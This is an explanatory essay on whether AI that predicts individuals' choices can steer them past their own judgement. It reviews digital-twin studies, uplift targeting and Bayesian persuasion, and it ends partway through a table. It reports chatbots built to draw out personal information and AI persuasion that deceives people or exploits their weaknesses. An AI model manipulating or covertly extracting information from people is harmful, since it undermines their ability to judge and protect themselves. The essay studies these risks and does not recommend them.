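# AI that predicts and steers human choices, and whether people can still judge messages for themselves

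## The assumption that people can judge messages for themselves

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. It mostly relies on large language models. These programs, trained on large amounts of text, can write an advertisement, answer an objection or hold a conversation for an hour. Given some information about a person, they can also predict what that person will say or choose. Much of the concern is about combining the two abilities, because a sender who can predict how someone will react can choose the message accordingly.

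Much of law and public life assumes that ordinary adults can judge messages well enough without help that nobody else needs to check the messages first. When a toothpaste maker promises the best clean you will ever feel, American courts mostly let the boast stand, on the ground that no reasonable buyer takes it literally. When the Federal Trade Commission examines a more specific claim, it takes the view of "a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances". News is treated similarly. If a newspaper reports, from an unnamed official, that two governments are close to a trade deal, no authority approves the story before it appears, so readers have to decide how far to trust the official.

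Campaign messages also assume that people can judge them for themselves. Suppose a voter gets a text two days before an election saying that the incumbent voted to raise water bills. She may have done so once, as part of a larger budget, and the voter has to decide whether that matters. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes how a few campaigns handed this kind of texting to chatbots in the 2026 American midterms. Voters still had to weigh the claims in those texts themselves.

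The assumption that people can judge messages for themselves allows for some mistakes. It requires only that people catch enough of the attempts to mislead them, and that whoever pays for a message cannot cause them to make mistakes at will.

### What the check consists of

People judge a message partly by recognising that somebody wants something from them. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, described how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics, and how to cope with them. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, summarise this knowledge as literacy in common marketing tactics plus assumptions about what marketers hope to gain from them. The model's central claim is that recognising a tactic changes the meaning of what a person sees. Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024), in *Conversational technology and reactions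 to withheld information*, give the example of a restaurant listing with no hygiene grade. A diner who doesn't know why businesses withhold information may put the gap down to a glitch, while one who does may decide that the restaurant is hiding something.

All of this depends on people noticing the attempt to persuade them. In brand placement, where a company pays for its product to appear in a television programme, viewers may see only entertainment. *This is Advertising! Effects of Disclosing Television Brand Placement on Adolescents* treats disclosure as a way to activate persuasion knowledge that viewers would otherwise not use. Recognising the attempt need not make people hostile to it. Isaac and Grayson (2017), in *Beyond Skepticism*, found that when a seller used a credible tactic, people who had their persuasion knowledge in mind could rate the seller and the product more favourably.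 Persuasion knowledge is therefore better understood as a way to distinguish between messages than as a defence against them.

Cognitive scientists call this sorting epistemic vigilance. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others, and that these run alongside comprehension. Some mechanisms assess the source. A reliable informant must be competent (she has real information) and benevolent (she means to share it), and both can vary with the subject. For example, you might trust a friend on Japanese prints, but less so when she has one to sell. Other mechanisms assess the content. Understanding a sentence brings a few related beliefs to mind, and a clash with those beliefs prompts a closer look. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is 22. Medical training takes years,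 so you must either doubt Lucy or stop believing that Gil is a doctor.

An older line of research suggested that people believe first and check later. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants invented definitions of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", followed by a signal that the statement was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues answer that nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so participants had no reason to spend effort on it. In a later experiment by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, the statements had consequences if false ("Patrick is a good father"), and the automatic acceptance disappeared. The reply is fair, but it implies that vigilance drops when a message seems not to matter, and plenty of advertising and political talk reaches people when their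 vigilance is low. Sperber and colleagues also grant that people, including trained ones, are poor at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour.

People who become suspicious of a message can resist it in several ways. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) groups these into four clusters, including contesting and avoiding messages. People contest a message by arguing against its content, discounting its source or objecting to its tactics. Discounting the source takes less effort than arguing back, because it requires attention to only one cue. A warning helps people argue back most when it comes far enough ahead of the message for them to prepare. People avoid messages by crossing the street to get away from a salesperson, for example, or by skipping over a banner on a web page. Ignoring a message takes almost no effort and works equally well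 against good and bad arguments.

In the remaining two clusters, people bolster the view they already hold or process the message in a biased way. These responses have less to do with good judgement. During the Clinton–Lewinsky affair, committed supporters of President Clinton responded to the news by deciding that honesty mattered less in a politician and intelligence mattered more. They successfully resisted persuasion, but a person who never changes her mind resists evidence as well as manipulation. Persuasion-resistance, meaning a person's ability to notice, check, argue against or ignore attempts at influence, is therefore only part of what the assumption requires.

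Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the vigilance paper, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion by preachers, politicians and advertisers fail, and that most people are fairly good at working out whom to trust. The host of his interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, summarised his view as being that people are "much too hard rather than too easy to influence". Advertising can still pay, because when several brands of soda are practically identical, a small nudge costs the buyer nothing and earns the company a lot. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that responding to such cues does not make people gullible, but points out that manipulators can exploit it.

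Mercier's case applies only partly to AI, for two reasons. His evidence is mostly about mass persuasion, in which everyone gets the same message and no one gets a reply to their objections. He also holds that people change their minds when a trusted source or a good argument gives them reason to. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) likewise takes the evidence to show that people respond to strong arguments over weak ones, and examines what happens when someone instructs a model to make strong-looking arguments for false conclusions. A persuader who could produce such arguments on demand could mislead people who aren't gullible.

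Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that people mostly tell the truth in large part because their listeners would otherwise catch them. The argument is about the evolution of human communication, and the philosopher Kourken Michaelian has disputed it. If Sperber is right, weaker checking would let more falsehoods through and also give senders less reason to be honest.

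### Persuasion, manipulation and the selected fact

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does by giving them reasons or information they can inspect and reject. Manipulation does so by deceiving them, bypassing their judgement or exploiting its weaknesses. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, draws much the same distinction and adds that people often conflate the two. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, deliberately sets the distinction aside and counts deception, attention hijacking and relationship-building as persuasion "broadly construed". Claims about how persuasive AI is can therefore mean quite different things depending on who makes them.

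The line is hardest to draw when every statement is true. Suppose a sender has forty accurate facts about a proposed railway. A model predicts that one resident, who sleeps badly and lives on a pension, will turn against the project if she hears the three about night-time noise and local taxes. The sender gives her those three, and she can check that each is true.

One view is that this is ordinary advocacy, since barristers and friends also choose which facts to mention. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Andy doubts that Steve has a girlfriend. Barbara believes Steve has one, but mentions only that he has been going to New York a lot. She picks the fact most likely to move Andy, and he remains free to find it unconvincing. Sperber and colleagues describe this as a normal way of dealing with a vigilant listener, in which the speaker starts from something he already believes or will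 readily accept and shows him what follows from it. On this view, noise and taxes are likewise real reasons, and they are the resident's own.

The opposing view is that she can inspect the facts she is given but not how they were selected. In economic theory this should not matter much, because a rational buyer assumes the worst about anything an interested seller leaves out, but people mostly don't do this. Gurney and colleagues cite a study which found that films released without being shown to critics first did better at the box office than reviewed films of similar quality, apparently because audiences inferred too little from the lack of reviews. Their own experiments are somewhat encouraging, since people became more critical of withheld information when it came up in a conversation, including one with Google's voice assistant, than when they read the same material in a listing. But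 a diner can notice a missing hygiene grade because he knows that such grades exist, whereas the resident has no list of forty facts to compare with her three.

Much of the disagreement is over whether the sender chose those facts because they bear on things she cares about or because she is tired and frightened at eleven at night, and whether they leave her with a false overall picture. The FTC's test for deception already addresses part of the second question, since it covers omissions as well as statements. The first question is harder for an outsider to answer, because a system that picks whatever moves her most may both appeal to what she cares about and exploit her tiredness and fear, without anyone having decided which it should do.

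### The argument that the safeguard could fail

The best-known statement of the worry comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In October 2023 he wrote that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed humans in general intelligence, and that the results might be very strange. Superhuman here should mean better than the best available people at the same task. Linch distinguishes this from three lower levels: the median person, the median professional and the human peak. A system could cause trouble well before reaching the superhuman level.

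Altman's forecast does not mention prediction. Lachman (2026) supplies that part by contrasting a billboard, whose motive anyone can see, with a pitch that is invisible, plays on one person's fears and vanities and arrives in the voice of a friend. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Models predict what individuals will think and do better than people can.
2. Such prediction lets a sender choose, for each person, the message that will move them.
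3. People's defences do not improve at the same rate.
4. So individual judgement stops being an adequate safeguard.

Step 1 requires a contest in which a model and human judges forecast the same person's answers from the same information. What the result shows depends on who the judges are, since a stranger is easier to beat than a spouse, and on what counts as a good score. If 80% of people would say yes to a question, a forecaster who always guesses yes is right 80% of the time without knowing anything about the person. People also don't always repeat their own answers when asked again, so their test-retest accuracy sets a practical ceiling on any forecast.

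An accurate forecast may still be useless to a persuader. Even if a model can predict with near certainty that a man will vote Conservative, no message can exploit that forecast if he would vote that way whatever he heard. Step 2 needs a forecast of uplift, which is how much a message changes a person's choice from what it would have been without the message. Researchers can test directly whether tailoring, which means choosing or writing a message to fit what is known about its recipient, helps by having the same model argue the same case with and without the personal data. The step is open to serious doubt because personalising the arguments made little difference in a large British experiment that Simon describes.

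Step 3 has a theory behind it but has not yet been tested much. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) suggests that a conversation with a chatbot may fail to trigger people's persuasion knowledge, because it looks like help and the chatbot has no visible stake in the outcome (the company running it may well have one). Fluency adds to the problem, because a person usually needs knowledge to speak easily about a hard subject, while a model produces equally smooth sentences when it is wrong. Maynard calls such traits "honest non-signals", meaning that they are real but don't carry the information they would in a human. He also notes that much of human scepticism is learned. People came to discount advertising over the twentieth century, and they may come to discount chatbots faster. The more suspicious diners in Gurney and colleagues' experiments are a small piece of evidence that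 conversation can put people on guard. Better evidence would come from repeating the same persuasion test over several years, with novices and heavy users, and from checking whether warnings and training reduce the effect.

Step 4 requires more than the first three steps. The sender must also be able to get the person's attention, which Tadepalli and Simon both regard as the harder part, and rival senders with the same tools must not cancel each other out. The relevant evidence is what happens to votes, purchases and beliefs outside the laboratory. The conclusion could also be true if steps 1 and 2 were false. A model that persuaded better than any human while using the same arguments on everybody would make it harder for people to judge messages for themselves, without predicting anyone. It therefore helps to distinguish three claims: that AI predicts individuals well, that AI persuades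 better than people do, and that AI persuades because it predicts individuals.

### How to read a persuasion experiment

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from randomised experiments. In a typical one, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. They are then randomly assigned either to a conversation in which the AI argues for the statement or to a control conversation, for instance about an unrelated subject. Afterwards they rate the statement again. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should differ on average only in what they talked about. If the first group's final ratings average 57 and the control group's average 47, the effect is ten percentage points.

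The British experiment, with more than 42,000 participants and 19 models, found a shift of roughly ten points. Simon compares this to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it. Reports often also give relative figures, which sound larger. Conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a single static message, depending on the model, but with a ten-point effect, that is a gap of about three points.

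An average also gives little information about any one person. An average shift of ten points could mean that everybody moved by ten, or that one participant in five moved by fifty and the rest didn't move. Nobody can be in both the treatment and control groups at once, so researchers never observe one individual's uplift and have to estimate it from people who resemble them. Participants have also agreed to take part, usually for pay, which removes the easiest defence, ignoring the message.

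The conclusions an AI persuasion experiment can support depend on its comparison group. Comparing the AI with an unrelated conversation shows whether it persuades at all. Researchers need human persuaders arguing the same case to similar participants to test whether the AI is more persuasive than people. They need the same AI without the personal data to test whether knowing about the person makes it more persuasive.

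## How accurately models predict what a person will do

The argument starts from the claim that models predict individuals better than people can. Researchers test this claim in much the same way whatever the subject. They gather data about a person, turn it into some representation of that person, have a model predict an answer or action that was withheld from it, and compare the prediction with what the person really did. Much of the disagreement about how predictable people are comes from that comparison.

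### From personal data to a prediction

Models can predict what a person will do from survey answers, social media posts, a supermarket's purchase records or a month of screenshots from the person's phone. Each kind of data has gaps. Modecrua, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026) point out in *Large Behavior Model* that the preferences people state in questionnaires often differ from what they later buy. Purchase records avoid that problem but cover only shopping.

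People also tell chatbots a great deal, and a chatbot can ask for more. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 502 people talked to different chatbots. Those built to draw out personal information got significantly more of it than the benign ones. The most effective strategies drew on the social side of privacy and kept people's sense of risk low.

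In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen describes work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, in which 16,000 people played social deduction games. The players had an incentive not to share information if their partner was an AI. Gausen calls AI systems "superhuman" at extracting the secret information, but she gives no effect size and does not say which human players the AI outperformed. Extracting a secret is a different skill from forecasting, though it can replace forecasting, because a system that gets someone to say what she wants has less need to infer it from her shopping.

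The simplest way to represent a real person is to put all the data about them into a language model's prompt and ask the model to answer as they would. A model used this way is called a digital twin. Other systems first condense the data into a short written profile, or into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for people who have similar records.

### Facebook likes, experiments and interviews

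The best-known results predate today's language models. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel took the Facebook likes of about 58,000 volunteers, condensed each person's likes into a short list of numbers, and fitted a statistical model to predict personal traits from those numbers. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model could tell which was which about 85% of the time, and given one gay man and one straight man, it could do so 88% of the time. Picking out the members of a small group from a whole population is harder than telling two people apart, because even a good model wrongly flags many people outside the group.

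Two years later Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared a similar model with people. Participants filled in a personality questionnaire, the model estimated their scores from their likes, and friends rated them on a short questionnaire. The model's estimates correlated with the participants' own scores at 0.56 and the friends' ratings at 0.49, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The model needed about ten likes to do better than a work colleague, 70 for a friend, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The popular claim that a computer knows you better than your husband or wife comes from this study. However, the comparison measured how well the model estimated personality scores, which is different from predicting how someone will vote or what would change their mind.

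Language models made it possible to predict people's answers to almost any question. Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur (2025) by further training an existing language model on more than ten million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur takes a participant's earlier choices in an experiment, for example between two slot machines with unknown odds, and predicts the next one. In most of the experiments, it predicted new participants' choices better than the models psychologists had designed for the purpose. The result is strong for laboratory tasks, where each choice follows closely on the last, but it is little evidence of how well Centaur would predict what participants do in the rest of their lives.

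Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed over 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model to create a "digital twin" of that person. The twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, report that a startup based on this work has raised $100 million. They also object that the data are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the interviews overlapped with the survey's questions.

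### The Columbia mega-study

Peng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, ran a larger test of digital twins. They started from a public dataset that *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes. In early 2025, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over four sessions totalling nearly two and a half hours. The questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability, economic games and well-known experiments on biased judgement, along with 40 decisions about whether to buy a product at a given price.

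For the mega-study, 23 researchers from different parts of social science designed 19 new studies and registered their 164 outcomes in advance. The outcomes included how willing participants were to share a particular article and how likely they were to apply for a particular job. The team invited the original participants back, and 1,784 of them took part in at least one study. Each participant's twin, a language model prompted with about 128,000 characters of that person's earlier answers, answered the same questions.

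To score a twin, the researchers took the distance between its answer and the person's answer, divided it by the length of the scale, and subtracted the result from one:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the two answers ÷ range of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the answers differ by 1 out of a possible 6, so the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The researchers calculated the same score for random answers, a model with no personal data, and a model with only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and party.

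| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full twin, over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 75% accuracy in the bottom row measures how close the twin's answers were to the person's, not the share it got exactly right. Random answers score 0.629 because two answers on a short scale can't be very far apart. If people's answers were spread evenly over a scale, always guessing the midpoint would miss by a quarter of the scale on average and score 0.75 without using anyone's data.

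The full twin scores 0.119 more than random answers. A model with no personal data already scores 0.105 more than random answers, because it has learned how people in general tend to answer. Adding demographics raises the score by 0.012. Adding everything else the participants disclosed, including personality tests and economic choices, raises it by another 0.002, which Peng and colleagues could not distinguish from chance.

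Accuracy of this kind reflects two abilities, forecasting people in general and telling one person from another. Suppose nearly everyone rates a charity 4 or 5 out of 5. A model that predicts 4.5 for everybody is only half a point off for nearly everyone, but it cannot pick out the people who would give a 5. The correlation across people measures the second ability directly, because it is high only if the people predicted to give higher answers than others actually do. For the full twins it averaged 0.197, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences between people that the predictions can account for, here about 4%.

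The personal data helped on this measure. With demographics alone, the correlation was 0.145, which accounts for about 2% of the differences. With the full twins, it was positive on 157 of the 164 outcomes, so they captured some real information about individuals, but very little given how much the participants had disclosed.

Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation for their interview-based twins, but they calculated it across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by distinguishing popular statements from unpopular ones, which takes little information about the individual. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated correlations both ways for other twins and found the same gap. Correlations across questions were medium to large, while most correlations across people were below 0.30.

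### How consistent people are

Some of the twins' errors were unavoidable because test-retest accuracy, or how consistently people answer the same questions twice, limits how accurate any forecast can be. Toubia and colleagues measured it by repeating 88 questions about two weeks after the third session. Averaged over 17 tasks, participants' second answers matched their first with an accuracy of about 82%.

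Researchers therefore often report a twin's accuracy as a share of the ceiling. The first twins built from Twin-2K-500 scored about 72% on the repeated tasks, or 88% of the ceiling, and the 85% that Park and colleagues reported is the same kind of ratio. Dividing by the ceiling corrects for people's inconsistency but not for the high score that random answers get. The 82% ceiling comes from Twin-2K-500's own tasks and is only a rough guide to the mega-study's new questions. If the ceiling for those questions were similar, random answers would reach 77% of it.

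A forecaster can also beat the ceiling without special insight. Suppose a woman says yes to a question four times out of five, roughly at random. Two of her answers to it will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a forecaster who always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. So a model that predicts a person's answers better than their own earlier answers do may have learned only what they usually say.

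### Newer models and better methods

Zhang and Ma repeated the original Twin-2K-500 test with six models, including the more recent DeepSeek V4-Flash. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, no real improvement on the first twins. On about half of the tasks, the correlation across people was no higher than random answers could produce. The test did not include the strongest models available in 2026, so the mega-study's weak results could still reflect the models of the time.

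The twins were also too rational, one of five distortions that Peng and colleagues had described. One scenario tests omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than harm from doing nothing. About 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine in this scenario, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of twins did in the five models for which Zhang and Ma give figures. Another experiment tests whether seeing an arbitrary high or low number shifts people's guesses about how many countries Africa has. Three of the models nearly always gave the correct answer, 54, whichever number they saw first. A persuader who wanted to exploit weaknesses in someone's judgement would learn little about those weaknesses from a twin that lacks them. This may be changing, since DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 known effects, while the other models reproduced five to seven.

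Posts are a more realistic source of data than a two-hour survey, because people publish them anyway. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a model given someone's Facebook posts could fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person would. The study used 125 people from the myPersonality project, the Facebook app through which Stillwell and Kosinski had collected their data. Having the posts did not consistently improve the predictions. On openness to experience, GPT-4 with the posts was off by an average of 0.50 points on a five-point scale, while Gemma, a much smaller model, was off by 0.47 without them. Drawing scores at random from the general population gave an average error of 0.68 points.

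The average also hid large differences between people. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 points for the quarter of participants with the highest openness scores and about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. Most participants scored high on openness, so a model that guesses high for everyone will look accurate overall but do badly on people with unusually low scores. The study used old or small models and typically less than 900 words of posts per person, so it is weak evidence about what a 2026 system could do with years of messages. Its method is worth copying because comparing each prediction with the one the model makes without the personal data shows whether the data mattered.

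Better use of the same twins can improve predictions considerably. In *SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), twins of 500 film-watchers rated 250 films, and their ratings correlated with the real people's at 0.349. The researchers then looked for patterns among the twins, such as people who like one film tending to dislike another, and applied them to the real people's ratings of other films. This predicted their ratings of a film for which the method had no human ratings, with a correlation of 0.516. Adding the same human ratings to the twins' prompts raised the correlation from 0.349 to only 0.406. Twins that copy individuals poorly can still contain useful information about how one preference relates to another.

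Another approach is to train a model specifically to predict people. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, an open Chinese language model trained further on questionnaires, personal writing, social media posts and published experiments. Chiron turns a person's records into a long list of numbers and subtracts the average over many people to find how that person differs from others. It then measures how closely the difference lines up with each of 109 traits, such as anxiety or conscientiousness, and uses the same list of numbers to predict the person's answers.

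In one demonstration, the researchers gave Chiron invented notes about a person's daily habits and replaced three disorganised habits with organised ones, one at a time. Chiron's prediction of how much the person would enjoy keeping employee records rose steadily, from 2.3 to 4.4 out of 5. The prediction of the model they had built Chiron from stayed close to 1 until the last replacement, then jumped to nearly 5.

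Over 29 domains, Chiron predicted 50.4% of withheld answers correctly, while three leading general-purpose models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) scored between 39.3% and 41.8%. A prediction counted only if it matched the answer exactly, so these figures are not comparable with the mega-study's 0.748. Most of the tests also resembled the training data. In four domains that Ye and colleagues had kept out of the prediction training, Chiron scored 39.1% and the best of the other models 37.0%. Specialised training helps, but much of the gain is on kinds of questionnaire that the model was trained on.

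### Predicting actions instead of answers

Someone who wants to influence people will often care more about what those people do on an ordinary day than about how they answer a questionnaire. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) used a month of phone screenshots from 20 people. A vision model turned 1.9 million images into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions, each covering about 15 seconds of phone use. The researchers trained a separate predictor, LongNAP, for each person. It takes the last 16 actions, guesses what the person is doing, uses that guess to search its notes on the person's past behaviour, and predicts the next eight actions, or roughly two minutes. During training, another language model compared each prediction with what happened next, and LongNAP was rewarded for close matches.

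On a later week of data, LongNAP scored 0.38 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The best alternative, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with examples from the same person's history, scored 0.27. About 17% of LongNAP's predictions broadly matched what the person did, as did 26% of its most confident predictions. That is impressive when someone could do thousands of different things next, but most predictions were still wrong. Some people were much easier to predict than others, with average scores from 0.30 to 0.46.

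Modecrua and colleagues at the company Amity trained a model on about 160,000 purchases by 1,500 customers of a retailer. Each customer's record becomes a written profile that covers details such as price sensitivity, favourite categories and repeat purchases. The model then predicts whether the customer will buy a given product, what else they will put in the basket, and how they will respond to a promotion. It averaged 88.7% on these tasks, compared with 80.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 scored 81.2% to the model's 68.9% at telling a real shopping trip from a decoy, and it was also well ahead on data from the online marketplace Shopee.

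Two details of the retail work matter more for persuasion than the headline figure. On a harder set of purchase questions, the model did little better than chance when the prompt contained no evidence about similar past purchases. Adding one clear line about how similar the product was to earlier purchases raised its accuracy to 95.9%. Much of its success therefore came from people's habit of buying the same sorts of things again. In a larger trial, extra training on groups of similar customers improved predictions of purchases by 15.2 points, but predictions of responses to promotions by only 2.7. Promotions are meant to change what people do, so habits are a weaker guide to how people respond to them.

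In *NextMe-800*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed one person much more closely. A volunteer wore glasses that recorded video, sound and where the volunteer was looking for nearly 800 hours over 126 days. The researchers turned the recordings into descriptions at five levels of detail, from actions lasting a few seconds to activities lasting over half an hour. Models made three predictions of what came next, and only the best one counted. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 0.38 for the next event, compared with 0.21 for repeating the last event. These averages also include six people from another recording project. For the next ten events taken together, the leading models scored about 0.20.

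Meng and colleagues gave one model up to about 30,000 of a person's past events, but most of the improvement in its predictions came from the first 100. Recent events show what someone is in the middle of doing, and the model tended to predict more of the same. It missed interruptions, such as when something catches a person's eye and she drops what she was doing. A longer history contains little that would help predict those.

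### Predicting the average of a group

To learn which of two slogans works better on its audience, a campaign needs only the average response to each, not a forecast for each person. Errors about individuals can cancel out in an average, but only if they point in different directions, and twins built on one model may all err in the same direction. In the mega-study, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. Peng and colleagues calculate that this makes the twins' average about as reliable as the average of ten real people.

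Forecasting how a message changes people's answers can be easier than forecasting the answers themselves, because a bias that shifts the treatment and control groups equally cancels out when researchers compare them. Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. In their 2024 preprint, which led to a 2026 *Nature* paper, the predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and the model did at least as well as human forecasters. The results were similar for experiments that had not been published when the model was trained, so it was not just recalling the answers.

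A high correlation means that a model ranks the effects well, but it can get their size badly wrong. Researchers usually express an effect in standard deviations, and simulated participants' answers vary too little, which inflates the effect. Suppose a message moves both real and simulated participants by half a point on a seven-point scale. If the real answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the effect is a third of a standard deviation. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of only 0.25 points, the effect is two standard deviations, six times as large.

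Ye and colleagues trained the model Chiron to reproduce both the average and the spread of human answers. On 15 experiments outside its training data, its predicted effect sizes were off by 0.22 standard deviations on average, while the three leading general-purpose models were off by between 1.25 and 3.9. It predicted the direction of the effect correctly 90.5% of the time. It also correctly identified 14 cases in which the experiment had found no significant effect, compared with between two and five for the other models, but it missed more of the real effects. A persuader could use forecasts like these to test messages on simulated audiences before paying to show them to anyone, but could not tell from an accurate group forecast which people a message would move.

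### Which people the models have beaten

Most of these results, including the scores for the mega-study, Chiron, LongNAP and the retail model, compare models with each other or with simple guesses. They therefore cannot show whether a friend or an experienced shopkeeper would have predicted better. Experts in the mega-study predicted how well the twins would perform, rather than what people would do, and they were generally wrong.

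Meng and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between models and people, using 24 moments from the volunteer's recordings. Four outside observers and the volunteer watched the 30 seconds of video before each moment, read the same 50 past events as the models, and predicted what came next. GPT-5.6-sol scored 0.349, the volunteer 0.336 and the observers 0.280. Under a different scoring method, the volunteer scored 0.366, GPT-5.6-sol 0.320 and the observers 0.174. Twenty-four moments from one person's life are too few to show whether the model or the volunteer predicts better, and the volunteer had already lived through them. The comparison suggests that a leading model can at least match strangers at guessing what someone will do next.

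Models have estimated personality scores better than friends, relatives and, with enough likes, spouses. They have also at least matched human forecasters at predicting the average effects of survey experiments and, in the AI Security Institute's result, unspecified human players at extracting secrets in a game. Predicting how a particular person will answer a new question or respond to a particular message is a different task, and we lack a comparison between models and people who know that person. The correlation of 0.197 is far from perfect, but the participants' own friends might have done worse.

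## How a prediction is turned into influence

A sender who predicts what people will do, but not how a message would change it, can end up contacting the wrong people. Suppose a charity can afford to write to only some of the people on its list. A regular donor has a 90% chance of giving without a letter and a 91% chance with one. Her neighbour, who has never given, has a 5% chance without a letter and a 15% chance with one. A model that ranks people by their likelihood of giving would correctly put the regular donor first. But a hundred letters to people like her would bring in one extra gift on average, compared with ten from the same number of letters to people like her neighbour.

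The charity should rank people by uplift instead:

uplift = chance of the choice with the message − chance of the choice without it

The sender then has to choose, for each person, the message with the highest predicted uplift. Uplift can be negative, as when a renewal reminder prompts a subscriber to cancel, so sometimes the best choice is to send nothing. For opinions, uplift is the person's predicted rating on a scale if they get the message minus their predicted rating if they don't.

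### What tailoring can add

In a hypothetical campaign with two messages, message A shifts half the audience by six points and message B shifts them by two, while the other half responds the opposite way. Sending everyone the same message produces an average shift of four points, whichever message it is. Sending each person the more effective message produces an average of six. A model that picks the more effective message for 60% of people produces 4.4 points (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2), only a fifth of the possible two-point gain.

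The gain from tailoring depends on the messages as well as the model. If each person's better message moved them by 4.5 points and their worse one by 3.5, perfect tailoring would add only half a point. A third message that moved everyone by seven points would do better than perfect tailoring of the first two, without using any personal data.

Uplift is also harder to learn than habits, because the campaign has to estimate it by sending messages at random and comparing similar people. In this example, a simple trial would find that A and B each move the audience by four points, and the campaign might conclude that the choice between them doesn't matter. It would see the difference only if it split the audience by the right trait, which it may not have thought of or may have no data on.

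### Steering someone who reasons perfectly

A sender can influence even a person who makes no mistakes. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if, after seeing the evidence, she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, but he must report the full outcome honestly, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

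Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees a result that points to guilt, she correctly concludes that the chance of guilt is 50%, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor planned the investigation this way.

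Her beliefs are right on average. She puts the chance of guilt at 0.5 for 60 defendants and at 0 for the other 40, which averages out to the 0.3 she started with. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that matching this average is the only limit that rational belief places on the sender. The prosecutor exploits the judge's all-or-nothing decision. He has no use for evidence that takes her far above her threshold, and he can let her become certain that someone is innocent because she would have acquitted that person anyway.

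The evidence does not make the judge's verdicts more accurate overall. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the investigation, she is right about 30 guilty and 40 innocent ones, which is again 70. Unlike the resident, who could not see how the sender had selected the three facts about the railway, the judge can see exactly how the prosecutor chose his tests. He still gets twice as many convictions as he would if the investigation revealed the full truth.

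The prosecutor must commit to an investigation before he knows the result and cannot bury a bad one, a constraint few advertisers or campaigns would accept. He also has to know the judge's threshold. If she convicts only when the chance of guilt is at least 0.6, the investigation designed for 0.5 produces no convictions. A prosecutor who knows the higher threshold orders a more accurate investigation, which points to only 20 of the 70 innocent defendants. Guilt is then 60% likely when the result is positive (30 out of 50), and the judge convicts 50 of the 100 defendants.

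| Chance of guilt after a positive result | Convictions if the judge's threshold is 0.5 | Convictions if her threshold is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 0% |
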